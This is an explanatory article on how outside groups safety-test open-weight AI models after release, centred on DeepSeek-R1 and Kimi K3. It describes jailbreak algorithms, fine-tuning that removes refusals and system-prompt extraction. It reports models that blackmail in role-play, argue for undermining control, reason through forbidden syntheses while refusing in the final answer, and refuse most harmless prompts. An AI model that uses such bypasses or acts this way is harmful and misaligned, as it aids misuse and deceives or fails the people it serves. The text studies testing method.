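# Rapid independent safety testing of open-weight AI models after release

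## How testing after a release works, and the DeepSeek-R1 case

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Training sets the model's parameters, also called weights, which are billions of numbers that store what it has learned. Some companies keep the weights on their own machines and sell access to the model. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The organisation that trained and released a model is its developer. Well-known open-weight families include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Zhipu AI's GLM, Moonshot AI's Kimi and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

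When a major open-weight model comes out, security firms, universities and nonprofits start testing it within days or weeks. They give the model harmful requests, some plain and some disguised, and count how often it complies. This is a form of red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. The tests can be very cheap, and the public usually sees only a single percentage from them. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model (one that writes out intermediate steps before it answers), drew the first large wave of such tests in January 2025. The most quoted result was a 100% rate of compliance with harmful requests.

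### Models, hosted services and refusals

DeepSeek's app is a hosted service, meaning that the company runs the model for users and adds its own filters. People who download R1 and run it themselves get only the model. A service filter is software outside the model that blocks harmful requests and blocks or withdraws harmful answers. DeepSeek calls its own a risk control system, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) attributes the worse performance of open models under attack to the lack of such a system in copies that people run themselves.

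A filter can account for many of the safe answers in a test. In *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025) gave the same 1,260 unsafe prompts to a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 and a beta version of OpenAI's o3-mini. OpenAI's interface rejected 565 of them as policy violations, apparently before the model had processed them. The team counted these rejections as safe answers and acknowledged that it had therefore tested OpenAI's whole system, not o3-mini in isolation. R1 ran on the team's own server, outside any hosted service. R1 gave unsafe answers to 11.98% of the prompts, and o3-mini to 1.19%. These figures fairly reflect what each system returned, but they compare R1 without a filter to o3-mini with one.

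The model's own resistance to harmful requests comes from refusal training. In its first and longest training phase, a model learns to continue text of every sort, including harmful text. The developer then trains it on harmful requests paired with refusals, or scores its answers and adjusts the weights towards those that score well. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) place R1's safety training in its last training stage, where DeepSeek used reinforcement learning (trial and error with scores) to improve helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning together. They do not consider this safety training extensive.

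Refusals learned this way are part of the weights, so anyone who holds the weights can train them away. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) calls R1's guardrails illusory and easy to remove. The team found the same weakness in three closed models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose owners let customers fine-tune them (train them further on examples the customers choose).

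### Jailbreaks, judges and rates

A direct request is a harmful request made without disguise. A jailbreak is an input built to make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Some jailbreaks are fixed texts that circulate in public, such as the persona prompts that the cybercrime-intelligence firm KELA tried on R1. Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI had already patched its recent models against that type. In other cases, a program or a second model writes a jailbreak for each request. Both kinds of jailbreak can work through text alone, with only an ordinary user's access.

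An experiment by Marjanović and colleagues shows most clearly how much results can differ between the two conditions. They took 200 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests that researchers use to compare models and attacks, and gave them to four models, first directly and then inside jailbreaks that R1 had written.

| Model | Harmful answers, direct request | Harmful answers, with attack |
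|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30.0% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.0% | 66.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.5% | 76.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.5% | 73.0% |

On direct requests, Google's small Gemma model looks sixty times safer than R1. Under attack, the four models score nearly the same, and Gemma does slightly worse than R1. Both columns are correct, but if a tester publishes only one, readers will get a quite different idea of what refusal training achieved depending on which one it is.

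The percentages in the right-hand column are attack success rates. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests in a test for which the tester judged that an attack worked:

attack success rate = requests for which an attack worked ÷ all harmful requests in the test

The formula doesn't specify how many attempts each request gets. A one-shot rate allows one attempt per request, while a best-of-K rate counts a request as a success if any of K attempts works. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then at least one of K succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. For example, a model that fails on one attempt in ten has a one-shot rate of 10%, but its best-of-20 rate is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Real attempts are seldom independent, since attack programs use failed attempts to adjust later ones, but allowing more attempts still raises the rate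 for the same model.

Conversation length also affects test results. In *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco report on closed models, Conley and Chang (2026) found that the models ranked differently when tested with single prompts than with multi-turn conversations. They warn that a single-turn rate alone may not be enough for safety decisions.

Testing also needs a judge, which is the person, rule or model that decides whether an answer is harmful and so whether an attack worked. Arrieta and colleagues used an older OpenAI model, GPT-3.5, to sort every answer into safe, unsafe or unknown, and then read all the unsafe and unknown answers themselves. For R1, GPT-3.5 marked 161 answers unsafe, and the team confirmed 148 of them. The team also found that all three answers marked unknown were unsafe, bringing the total to 151. Nobody reread the 1,096 answers that GPT-3.5 had marked safe, so the true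 count may be higher. Some disputes had no technical answer. The team, all in Spain, notes that readers in countries with other views on civilian firearms might have classified one of the cases differently.

### Who tests, and why so soon

Security vendors are usually among the first to test a new model. They sell protection for AI systems, so a jailbreak of a famous model is both a finding and advertising for their products. Enkrypt AI (2025), which sells AI security and compliance software, announced eleven days after R1's release that the model was eleven times more likely than OpenAI's o1 to generate harmful content.

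University groups want publishable findings, often about a testing method as much as about the model. Arrieta's team, from Mondragon University and the University of Seville, had recently built ASTRAL, a tool that generates unsafe prompts automatically. It writes three prompts for each combination of 14 categories of harm, six writing styles and five persuasion techniques, or 1,260 in total. The team had generated the prompts in November 2024, so when R1 appeared they only had to run them.

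Nonprofits tend to focus on how developers behave. FAR.AI, the AI safety research organisation behind *Illusory Safety*, argues in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that companies should report safety tests from before and after they add safeguards. Government institutes' evaluations come later and are broader. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. Its concerns went beyond jailbreaks. NIST, the standards agency to which CAISI belongs, presented security weaknesses and censorship in the DeepSeek models as possible risks to application developers, consumers and national security.

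Large companies also test released models, some with domestic rules in mind. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), from the telecoms operator China Unicom, based its assessment on the risk categories of a Chinese government standard, because nearly all earlier tests of R1 had been in English.

None of these groups needs permission to test an open-weight model. The Spanish team could test o3-mini before its release only because OpenAI had admitted the team to an early-access programme. It began those tests on 21 January. A week later, on 28 January, it began testing R1 without asking anyone, using a server with one graphics card. The full R1 has 671 billion parameters and was too large for that server.

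The released files also cannot be recalled. After researchers extracted the hidden standing instructions of DeepSeek's chatbot and notified the company, DeepSeek fixed the flaw, according to SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test*. A developer cannot make such a fix to copies of a model that others have downloaded. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* found that an older, publicly known bypass worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model. Every copy already downloaded will remain vulnerable to it. Testing after release cannot change the released files, but it can inform people deciding whether to build on the model and a developer training the next one.

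Often nobody has published any other safety evidence. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, which reviews company reports, lists no safety evaluation for R1 and only basic ones for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5. On the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks of Meta's Llama 3.1, it lists little more than a vague sentence that the company had detected no meaningful uplift. The current version of DeepSeek's paper contains a safety assessment, but outside testers in January 2025 had none to check their results against.

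The chatbot's release on 20 January drew wide publicity. TechRadar's *Experts warn DeepSeek is 11 times more dangerous than other AI chatbots* reports that about 12 million people downloaded it within two days.

### The Cisco and University of Pennsylvania study

The best-known test of R1 came from Robust Intelligence, an AI security firm that Cisco acquired in 2024, working with researchers at the University of Pennsylvania. The team published it as a blog post on Friday 31 January 2025, a date inferred from *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* (Dyos, 2025). The team said it tested R1 because the press had covered the model's performance at length but barely mentioned its security.

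The team drew 50 of HarmBench's 400 requests uniformly at random and ran an automatic jailbreaking algorithm on each one against R1 and five other models. Software checked whether the model had refused, and people verified the jailbreaks. The attack success rate was the percentage of requests for which the algorithm found a jailbreak. The assessment cost less than $50.

The 50 prompts were therefore the harmful requests, which the algorithm turned into jailbreaks. Dyos confused the two and wrote of 50 common jailbreak prompts. The mistake is easy to make because the post's own wording, that R1 failed to block a single harmful prompt, sounds as though the model answered whatever anyone asked. The later direct-request figure of 30.0% on HarmBench is good evidence that it did not.

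The team set every model's temperature to 0. Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each next piece of text. The model gives every candidate i a score z_i and picks it with a probability proportional to exp(z_i/T), where T is the temperature. As T approaches 0, the model always picks the most likely candidate, so the same prompt should produce the same answer on a second run. Cisco gave this reproducibility as its reason for the setting. ITPro's *DeepSeek R1 has taken the world by storm* wrongly describes the setting as a way to make models follow their guardrails as strictly as possible. At temperature 0 a model gives its most likely answer, which may be harmful under a good jailbreak. Most people also run models at other temperatures. Arrieta and colleagues left R1 at their software's default of 0.8 because they expected typical users to do the same.

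R1 failed on all 50 requests. The last column below follows from the rates.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Attack success rate | Requests out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | open | 100% | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | open | 96% | 48 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | closed | 86% | 43 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | closed | 64% | 32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | closed | 36% | 18 |
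| o1-preview | OpenAI | closed | 26% | 13 |

Most readers got the comparison models' rates from the trade press. ITPro listed all of them, Gizmodo also gave 96% for Llama, and *Cisco Researchers Shred DeepSeek, Blast Its "Safety and Security"* (Fisher, 2025) gave 86% for GPT-4o. ITPro printed 26% for both Claude and o1-preview, but the Claude figure should be 36%. SecurityWeek gave 26% for o1 and a range of 36% to 96% for the rest, and since the other four rates are known, only Claude's can be 36%. ITPro's breakdown supports this. It lists Claude at 87.5% on cybercrime requests and 26.24% on average in the other categories, and the overall rate should fall between the two. Seven of eight cybercrime requests and eleven of the remaining 42 would make 18 of 50, or 36%.

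The results for R1 and Llama 3.1 405B differ by two requests, too few in a sample of 50 to rank one above the other. The 37-request gap between R1 and o1-preview is large enough to rank them, but its cause is much less clear. Cisco credited o1's guardrails with blocking most attacks, but o1-preview was available only as a hosted service, and the o3-mini test showed that such a service may reject a prompt before the model handles it.

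The team left out several things that a second tester would need:

- the number of attempts the algorithm could make on each request
- the algorithm itself, beyond a remark that it went further than the team's earlier method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning
- the 50 sampled requests, and which of HarmBench's seven categories was missing from the six that the post says they covered
- whether the team ran R1's weights itself or reached the model through a hosted service, and which size of R1 it used (a reader asked about the size in the comments)
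- the rule by which an answer counted as a success

The attack budget is the most serious of these gaps. The rate is defined by whether the algorithm *found* a jailbreak, which suggests a search and therefore a figure closer to a best-of-K rate than a one-shot rate. Without knowing K, the number of attempts allowed, we can't tell how hard R1 was to break. It might have complied on the first attempt every time, or only on the fortieth. This affects the comparison between the six models less than it affects the 100% figure taken alone, since all six presumably faced the same algorithm. On the last item, the post reports only that R1 gave an "affirmative answer" to every request, and such an answer can be wrong, vague or useless.

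Cisco also suggested that DeepSeek's low-cost training methods, including reinforcement learning and self-evaluation through written-out reasoning, may have compromised R1's safety mechanisms. ITPro objected that no direct evidence linked the training to the result. The study's own results support a better objection. Llama 3.1 405B, which is not a reasoning model, did almost as badly as R1, and o1-preview, the only other reasoning model in the test, did best. A proper check would keep the developer and base model the same and vary the training. Marjanović and colleagues came closer to that by comparing R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which was built from the same base model. R1 gave harmful responses to 30.0% of direct requests, against 18.0% for V3. The gap was widest for chemical and biological requests, at 46.4% against 3.6%. They treat this as raising a question about reasoning training, which seems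 about right, because V3 and R1 also differ in the amount and kind of safety training they received.

### The other tests of R1, January to April 2025

Cisco was neither the first to publish nor the last.

- **27 January:** KELA, a week after the release, reported jailbreaking R1 across a wide range of scenarios (Fortune carried the findings).
- **28 January:** Arrieta and colleagues began their 1,260-prompt run and had a paper out before the end of the month.
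- **31 January:** Enkrypt AI published its comparison with o1 on the same day as Cisco's post.
- **3 February:** Murphy and colleagues reported that fine-tuning strips the refusals from a 70-billion-parameter R1.
- **February:** Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, from two University of California campuses and Cisco Research, ran R1 and other reasoning models through established safety benchmarks.
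- **February:** Zhang and colleagues tested R1 and V3 in Chinese, and cited further tests by the security firms Adversa AI and Chatterbox Labs.
- **March:** *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) put 3,100 test cases, available in Chinese and English, to R1 and V3, and added a second set with jailbreaks.
- **April:** Marjanović and colleagues published their 200-request comparison.

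The headline harmful-answer rates from these three months were 0%, 12%, 30%, 72.5% and 100%, all for a model that everybody called R1. The 0% comes from China Unicom's benchmark, where R1 refused 67.60% of the risky questions and the judge found no harm in any of its other answers. Yet the China Unicom paper, by Zhang and colleagues, includes an example in which R1, asked in Chinese, offered ways to practise age discrimination through workplace culture, so the threshold for counting an answer as harmful was evidently high. Most of the spread comes from differences in method like this one. Cisco used an attack algorithm, while China Unicom measured refusals without one. Marjanović's team used Llama-Guard, a model built to classify unsafe text, as its judge, while the Spanish team used GPT-3.5 and also checked answers itself.

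The name R1 also covers more than one model. Alongside the full R1, DeepSeek had released a set of distilled models, which are smaller and trained on the outputs of the larger one, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. Murphy and colleagues tested the largest of these, which DeepSeek had built on Meta's Llama. The 70-billion-parameter version on the Spanish server belongs to the same set. Neither team tested the 671-billion-parameter model that had made the news.

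## Choosing and recording the system to test

The names "DeepSeek-R1" and "Kimi K3" each cover several systems, so a tester has to choose one. The tester chooses the weights, who runs them, whether to include a service filter, and whether the model reasons before it answers. The model's numerical precision and other settings also matter, and software will choose them if the tester doesn't. Any of these choices can change how often the model gives harmful answers, so a result applies only to the system that was tested.

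### Full or distilled: the ASTRAL comparison

The Spanish team's paper has DeepSeek-R1 in its title, but the team ran a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B that DeepSeek had trained further. According to the paper *DeepSeek-R1*, the company fine-tuned its distilled models on 800,000 examples produced with R1 and gave them no reinforcement learning. The full R1 did get reinforcement learning, during which a second model scored its answers for safety. DeepSeek had trained that second model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) notes that no such safety training is on record for the distilled models. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) lists six distilled models, four built on Qwen models and two on Llama. Arrieta and colleagues also misname their model in their closing answers, calling it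 DeepSeek-V1 twice and DeepSeek-V2 once.

Zhou and colleagues put the full R1, the 70B version and the original Llama through the same tests.

| Share of safe answers | Full R1 | R1 70B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AirBench (prompts based on regulations and company policies) | 51.6% | 46.0% | 52.9% |
| MITRE (requests for help with cyberattacks) | 7.4% | 22.3% | 27.1% |
| Code interpreter (attempts to misuse a tool that runs code) | 49.6% | 43.2% | 70.4% |

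The full model did better than the 70B version on two of these tests and much worse on the third, so no rule can convert one model's results into the other's. The 70B version also did worse than Llama on all three, and Zhou's team concluded that distillation had lowered safety in every test. Their jailbreak results are an exception, since the attacks succeeded more often against Llama (82.11%) than against the 70B version (74.56%).

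Arrieta's team confirmed by hand that 11.98% of the R1 70B version's answers to the team's 1,260 prompts were unsafe, compared with 1.19% of o3-mini's. Three team members discussed the borderline cases until they agreed. R1's failures were most common on financial and property crime. The team found R1's failures clearer and more detailed than o3-mini's, many of which were borderline.

The 70B version gave at least 151 unsafe answers when run with the default settings of Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own machine. This result doesn't show how often the full R1 would give unsafe answers, or even whether it would do so more or less often than the 70B version.

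The tenfold gap also depends on the 565 prompts that OpenAI's interface rejected. Without them, o3-mini gave 15 unsafe answers to 695 prompts, or 2.2%. Excluding them doesn't fully correct the comparison, because the interface did not reject prompts at random. The paper contains a better comparison with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which the team had tested on the same prompts before OpenAI's interface began rejecting prompts in this way. GPT-3.5 marked 59 of GPT-4's answers and 79 of GPT-4o's as unsafe, compared with 161 for the 70B version of R1 before anyone checked by hand. By that measure, R1 gave about twice as many unsafe answers as GPT-4o.

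### Who runs the model

Testers can use the developer's hosted service, rent access from another company that hosts a copy, or run the weights on their own hardware.

DeepSeek's service filter checks each query against a list of keywords and sends any matching conversation to DeepSeek-V3, which reviews it against written safety standards. The system then decides whether to withdraw the conversation. Because this review happens after the model has answered, a tester should record both the answer and whether the service withdrew the conversation.

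A third-party host may not run the model as released, even if it adds no filter. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) warns that the model name a host displays does not prove that the weights are the same. Hosts may store the parameters in fewer bits, fine-tune the model, add safety layers, rewrite prompts or change default settings. Several of the paper's authors work for a company whose service supplied the data, which they declare as a conflict of interest. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) also considers dishonest hosts, which could serve a different model under the requested name or send only likely test prompts to the genuine model. Safety tests would be easy to recognize because many use public collections such as HarmBench.

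A host may swap in a cheaper model for some requests. No single answer can reveal this, so detecting it requires statistical analysis of many answers. The method in *API-TAIL* (2026) uses only the returned text. On 26 honest services, it raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time. When a host substituted another model for 10% of requests, the method caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 trial settings. A team with a few days to test a new release will seldom run such a check, but it can at least name the host and repeat part of the test on a second host.

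How testers access a model can affect test results more than the model itself does. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave identical biology research prompts to a panel of leading models and found refusal rates up to 94.5 percentage points apart. The difference was concentrated in Anthropic's service, where nearly all refusals carried the same safety-policy code, so the paper attributes it to the access path rather than the weights.

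Running the weights locally removes most of these doubts, but few testers can afford to do this for the largest models. DeepSeek's example instructions for running the full R1 use 16 data-centre graphics processors, and Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is about four times as large.

### Two configurations of Kimi K3

Moonshot released K3's weights on 27 July 2026. Two weeks later, *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), published under the name Anzen Research, reported results from two configurations of the model. One was Moonshot's own service, with reasoning on and its filter active. The other was a copy of the official weights hosted by the cloud company Together, with reasoning off and no filter. Besides harmful requests, the audit tested blackmail in role-played scenarios, honesty under pressure and willingness to persuade people of harmful things.

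| Measure | Moonshot's service, reasoning on, filter on | Together, reasoning off, no filter |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail in a role-played scenario | 4% | 22% or 26%, depending on the judge |
| Persuasion attempts, topics about undermining control | 7% | 95% |
| Persuasion attempts, plainly harmful topics | 0% | 58% |
| Honesty score (higher is more honest) | 0.94 | 0.508 |
| Refusals of harmless prompts | 70% | 4.0% |
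| Refusals of harmful prompts | 98% | 86.5% |

Each configuration was tested on 100 blackmail episodes, so a difference of 18 points or more is unlikely to be due to chance. The choice of configuration also changes where K3 ranks. Agarwal tested three comparison models in the same period. On blackmail, GPT-4o scored 13%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 98%. K3 looks safer than GPT-4o on Moonshot's service but less safe on Together's. On honesty, it drops from first of the four models to third. The comparison models were each tested in only one configuration, so their scores may be just as sensitive to that choice.

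We can't tell from the audit which change caused the differences, because the host, the filter and the reasoning setting all changed together. Agarwal attributes the fall in honesty to switching off reasoning, but no run changed that setting alone. Running K3 on Together with reasoning on would have separated the effect of reasoning from the effects of the host and filter. The refusals of harmless prompts are easier to explain, because most of the harmless prompts in that test got an empty answer on Moonshot's service, which points to a filter. A tester who scored every empty answer as a refusal by the model would have concluded that K3 itself refused most of these prompts.

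This audit is self-published and has one named author, so readers have to do some of the checking that a reviewer would normally do. The audit describes all its logs as public, but K3's answers to individual questions in two knowledge tests are missing, according to its methods section. The over-refusal test is listed with 500 prompts in the methods and 1,000 in the list of runs. The text also gives a single jailbreak score for K3 without naming the configuration, which the audit itself advises against. These problems don't undermine the main finding, because it rests on differences far larger than such slips would produce.

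### Reasoning on or off

Some models let the user switch reasoning off, so a tester can compare both modes with the same weights. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) did this with four small Qwen3 models. Turning reasoning on made unsafe answers more common at every size, from 31.7% to 40.8% at 1.7 billion parameters but only from 18.3% to 20.0% at 8 billion. *SafeRBench* (2025) instead found that reasoning made the smallest and largest models in the same family less safe and the mid-sized ones safer.

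In the *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), which used direct requests, the rate for the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 rose from 12.5% to 30.0% with reasoning on. For DeepSeek-V3.1, it fell from 28.3% to 26.7%, a difference of about two prompts in 120. Reasoning doesn't seem to change the rate in a consistent direction, so a tester can't correct for the setting afterwards. It makes sense to test the mode that most people will use, and both modes if time allows.

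### Disallowed content in the reasoning: the Ubicloud study

Reasoning also raises the question of which text to judge, the reasoning or the final answer. Most benchmarks grade only the answer.

Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) looked at both. Ubicloud, a cloud services vendor, commissioned the study from a firm called Superagent.sh and published it on its blog. The study recommends guardrails (protective software around a model) and proposes building them as a next step, so the people behind it had a commercial reason to find that open-weight models need protection.

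The study compared three open-weight models with Claude Opus 4.8 in five areas: harmful requests, jailbreaks, hidden instructions in documents, protection of secrets, and faithfulness to sources. It began with published benchmarks. Then an attacking agent, driven by the open-weight model GLM-5.2, devised 12 to 15 attacks on each model in each area. In this second stage, a model failed if disallowed content appeared in its answer or its reasoning.

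| Model | Benchmark score (higher is safer) | Score against the attacking agent | Confirmed failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.95 | 90.0 | 6 of 60 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 93.77 | 58.1 | 27 of 64 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 93.55 | 50.2 | 31 of 63 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.90 | 35.3 | 40 of 63 |

In one case, Nemotron refused in its final answer to help with a disallowed chemical synthesis, but it had already worked through the synthesis in technical detail in its reasoning. A judge who saw only the answer would have recorded a refusal. Claude failed in a similar way once, though its reasoning revealed less. In another case, DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning included a secret from its instructions, but its final answer was harmless. This example is weaker because the instructions forbade disclosure only in the final answer, so DeepSeek arguably obeyed them.

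Ubicloud changed the attacks and the grading at the same time, so the drop of 36 to 44 points for the open-weight models doesn't measure what answer-only grading misses. Ubicloud also doesn't report how many of the failures appeared only in the reasoning, and some were plainly visible in the answer. Each area had so few attacks that one failure moves its score by about eight points. Some services return a summary of the reasoning instead of the original text, and Ubicloud doesn't specify which it read for Claude.

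A tester has to judge the same output twice to isolate the effect of grading. Zhou and colleagues did this for R1. On their jailbreak set, the judge rated 33.2% of the full model's final answers safe but only 18.9% of its reasoning. The reasoning scored worse on all four test sets where they compared the two, and for the 70B version as well. In DeepSeek's own HarmBench results without the service filter, R1's safety score also fell, from 58.0% with the reasoning hidden to 35.0% with it shown.

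The more relevant figure depends on who can read the reasoning. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read all of it, so a test of misuse should count harmful content in either the reasoning or the answer. If a company's app neither shows nor stores the reasoning, the answer-only rate is closer to what its customers will see. Testers can easily report both, since the second figure only requires running the judge again.

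Ubicloud suggests that Anthropic's guardrails explain most of the gap between Claude and the other models, but acknowledges that it did not test this. It describes the open-weight models as much closer to bare weights. However, it accessed DeepSeek and Kimi through their developers' services, and Moonshot's service blocked three prompts before they reached Kimi. Ubicloud left blocked prompts out of its scores, whereas Arrieta's team had counted such prompts as safe.

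### Precision, prompts, temperature and date

People often quantize a model, rounding its parameters to fit it into less memory, commonly from 16 bits each to 4. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared 4-bit copies of three small models with the originals. On 400 jailbreak prompts, compliance fell from 45.0% for the original Llama-3.2-3B to 34.8% for its 4-bit copy. In a separate test that forced the opening words of a compliant answer, the rate of continuing to harmful content rose from 18.0% for the original Qwen2.5-3B to 24.2% for its 4-bit copy. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either test.

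Another popular 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, changed neither Llama nor Qwen2.5. A tester should therefore name the format, because "4-bit" alone is too vague. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) reports that refusal rates on its medical-safety prompts ranged from 10.2% to 74.9% across models at 16 bits. The 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-7B refused 30.7% of the prompts, compared with 37.3% for the original. Precision matters less than the choice of model, but it can create or hide a small difference between two models.

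Arrieta's team did not report the precision of the 70-billion-parameter model it ran. At 16 bits, the parameters take up 140 gigabytes, and the team's graphics card had 48. The team probably ran a quantized copy, though it could have kept part of the model in the server's slower main memory. Ollama's defaults also limited each output to 2,048 tokens, the pieces of text a model writes one at a time. R1's reasoning counts toward that limit, so some answers may have been cut off before any harmful content appeared. Kaya found that cut-off answers are also harder to judge. Human labels and the automatic judge disagreed on 27.9% of them, compared with 12.9% of complete answers.

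The tested system also includes the system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's message. Ubicloud added one only where a benchmark required it. Even if a tester adds no system prompt, the model may still receive extra text, because software wraps each message in a template. Llama's template includes the date, so Kaya had to use the same date in every run to keep results from different days comparable.

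*The Instability of Safety* (2025) varied the temperature and the random seed (the number that starts the random choices) for four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. For between 6.7% and 12.0% of prompts, the models refused in some runs but not in others. Agarwal used each provider's default temperature and didn't report the values, so his runs would be hard to repeat if a provider changed its default.

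Dates matter because models change under the same name. In the FlagEval report, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 30.0% with reasoning on, and a later version, labelled 2507, scored 9.2%. Unlike a downloaded file, a hosted service can change from one day to the next. Arrieta's team couldn't tell whether the public release of o3-mini would keep the filter that had rejected many of the team's prompts.

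### The minimum record

A reader should expect to find these details in any published test:

- the exact model, with its size and release version, and the base model if it is a distilled one
- who ran it and with what software, plus a checksum for downloaded weights (a short code that changes if the files change)
- any known service filter, the number of blocked, withdrawn or empty answers, and how the tester scored them
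- the reasoning setting, and whether the judge read the reasoning, the final answer or both
- the numerical precision and the name of the format
- the full system prompt, or a statement that there was none, and any changes to the template
- the temperature, the limit on output length and the number of runs per prompt
- the dates of the first and last runs
- the same details for every comparison model, with "unknown" wherever a company does not disclose them

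## Choosing the prompts and the attacks

After choosing a system, a tester must decide which harmful requests to send and whether to disguise them. The choice of requests can change a model's score considerably. Stanford's HELM project runs many models through the same standard tests, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists some of the scores, where 1 is the safest. DeepSeek-R1 scored almost as high as OpenAI's GPT-5 on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of plainly dangerous requests (0.98 against 1.00), but less than half as high on HarmBench (0.47 against 0.98).

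Teams that use the same prompts can get similar results. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) gives R1 an average of 0.48 on AirBench, close to the 51.6% rate of safe answers that Zhou's team found. R1's scores in the Institute's report vary widely by type of risk, from 0.28 on system and operational risks to 0.59 on legal and rights-related ones.

### What HarmBench contains

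To build *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 summarise the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, then wrote by hand 510 requests that they judged to violate laws or widely held norms. A text-only test uses 400 of these, because the other 110 include an image. The seven categories are cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, copyright violations, misinformation, harassment, illegal activities, and general harm.

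The 400 text requests also come in three forms:

- 200 standard requests, each complete in a sentence or so
- 100 contextual requests, which supply a passage of background and ask for something based on it
- 100 copyright requests, which ask for protected text

The prompts include contextual requests because a search engine can already answer many standard ones. One contextual request is for a misleading email about election fraud, written to persuade a voter whose personal profile is in the prompt. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) notes that such realistic context substantially raises jailbreak success rates.

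Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, found large differences between the three forms. Their attacks on a 32-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model succeeded on 78% of contextual requests, 48% of standard ones and none of the copyright ones. The older of the two GPT-4 versions they tested reproduced protected text on 11% of copyright requests. Copyright requests can therefore raise or lower a model's overall attack success rate while providing little evidence of whether it gives dangerous help. DeepSeek has cited them to explain its own weak HarmBench score.

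Suppose a model never complies with copyright requests, which make up a quarter of the test. If its overall compliance rate is 40%, it complies with 53% of the other requests. A random sample of 50 of the test's 400 requests will contain 12 or 13 copyright requests on average, but anything from 7 to 18 would be unsurprising. The model would score about 46% on a sample with 7 copyright requests and about 34% on one with 18.

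If copyright was the category missing from Cisco's random sample of 50, the team almost certainly didn't draw from all 400 requests, because a random draw would miss all 100 copyright requests less than one time in a million. A category with only 20 requests would be missing from about 6% of such samples.

Small samples also make the results for each category very rough. Cisco's rates imply that it used eight cybercrime requests, so a single answer changed that category's rate by 12.5 percentage points. A tester who can run only a few dozen requests does better to draw the same number from each category and report copyright separately.

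### Harmless twins and over-refusal

HarmBench has no harmless requests, so it doesn't measure over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request such as a programmer's question about how to kill Python threads (parts of a running program). A model that refused everything would get a perfect score. A test with only harmful prompts would have made Moonshot's Kimi K3 service look excellent, although the service refused most harmless prompts too.

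*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) pairs every harmful request with a similar harmless one. For example, one harmful request asks for a modernised version of the 1950 Brink's robbery in Boston that defeats current security systems, and its harmless counterpart asks for an account of what happened. Experienced red-teamers wrote the 500 single-message jailbreaks in March and April 2025 for a team at Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, and a second expert reviewed each one. By main subject, 180 concern chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 132 concern political violence and terrorism, and 188 concern crime and fraud. The team left out cyberattacks because it saw no objective way to score them automatically.

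Each harmful prompt has its own checklist of four to seven yes-or-no questions about the response. Three judge models answer the questions, and the risk score is the average share of questions that get a majority of yes votes. A response can therefore count as partly harmful, so a risk score of 40 does not mean that 40% of attacks succeeded.

Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard adds a private set of prompts, bringing the total to about 1,010 harmful prompts. It covers five of the six models in Cisco's test, and o1 instead of the sixth, o1-preview.

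| Model | Cisco's attack success rate | FORTRESS risk score | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 74.39 | 0.49% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 96% | 20.61 | 6.03% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 47.18 | 1.68% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64% | 53.86 | 3.17% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 12.96 | 21.07% |
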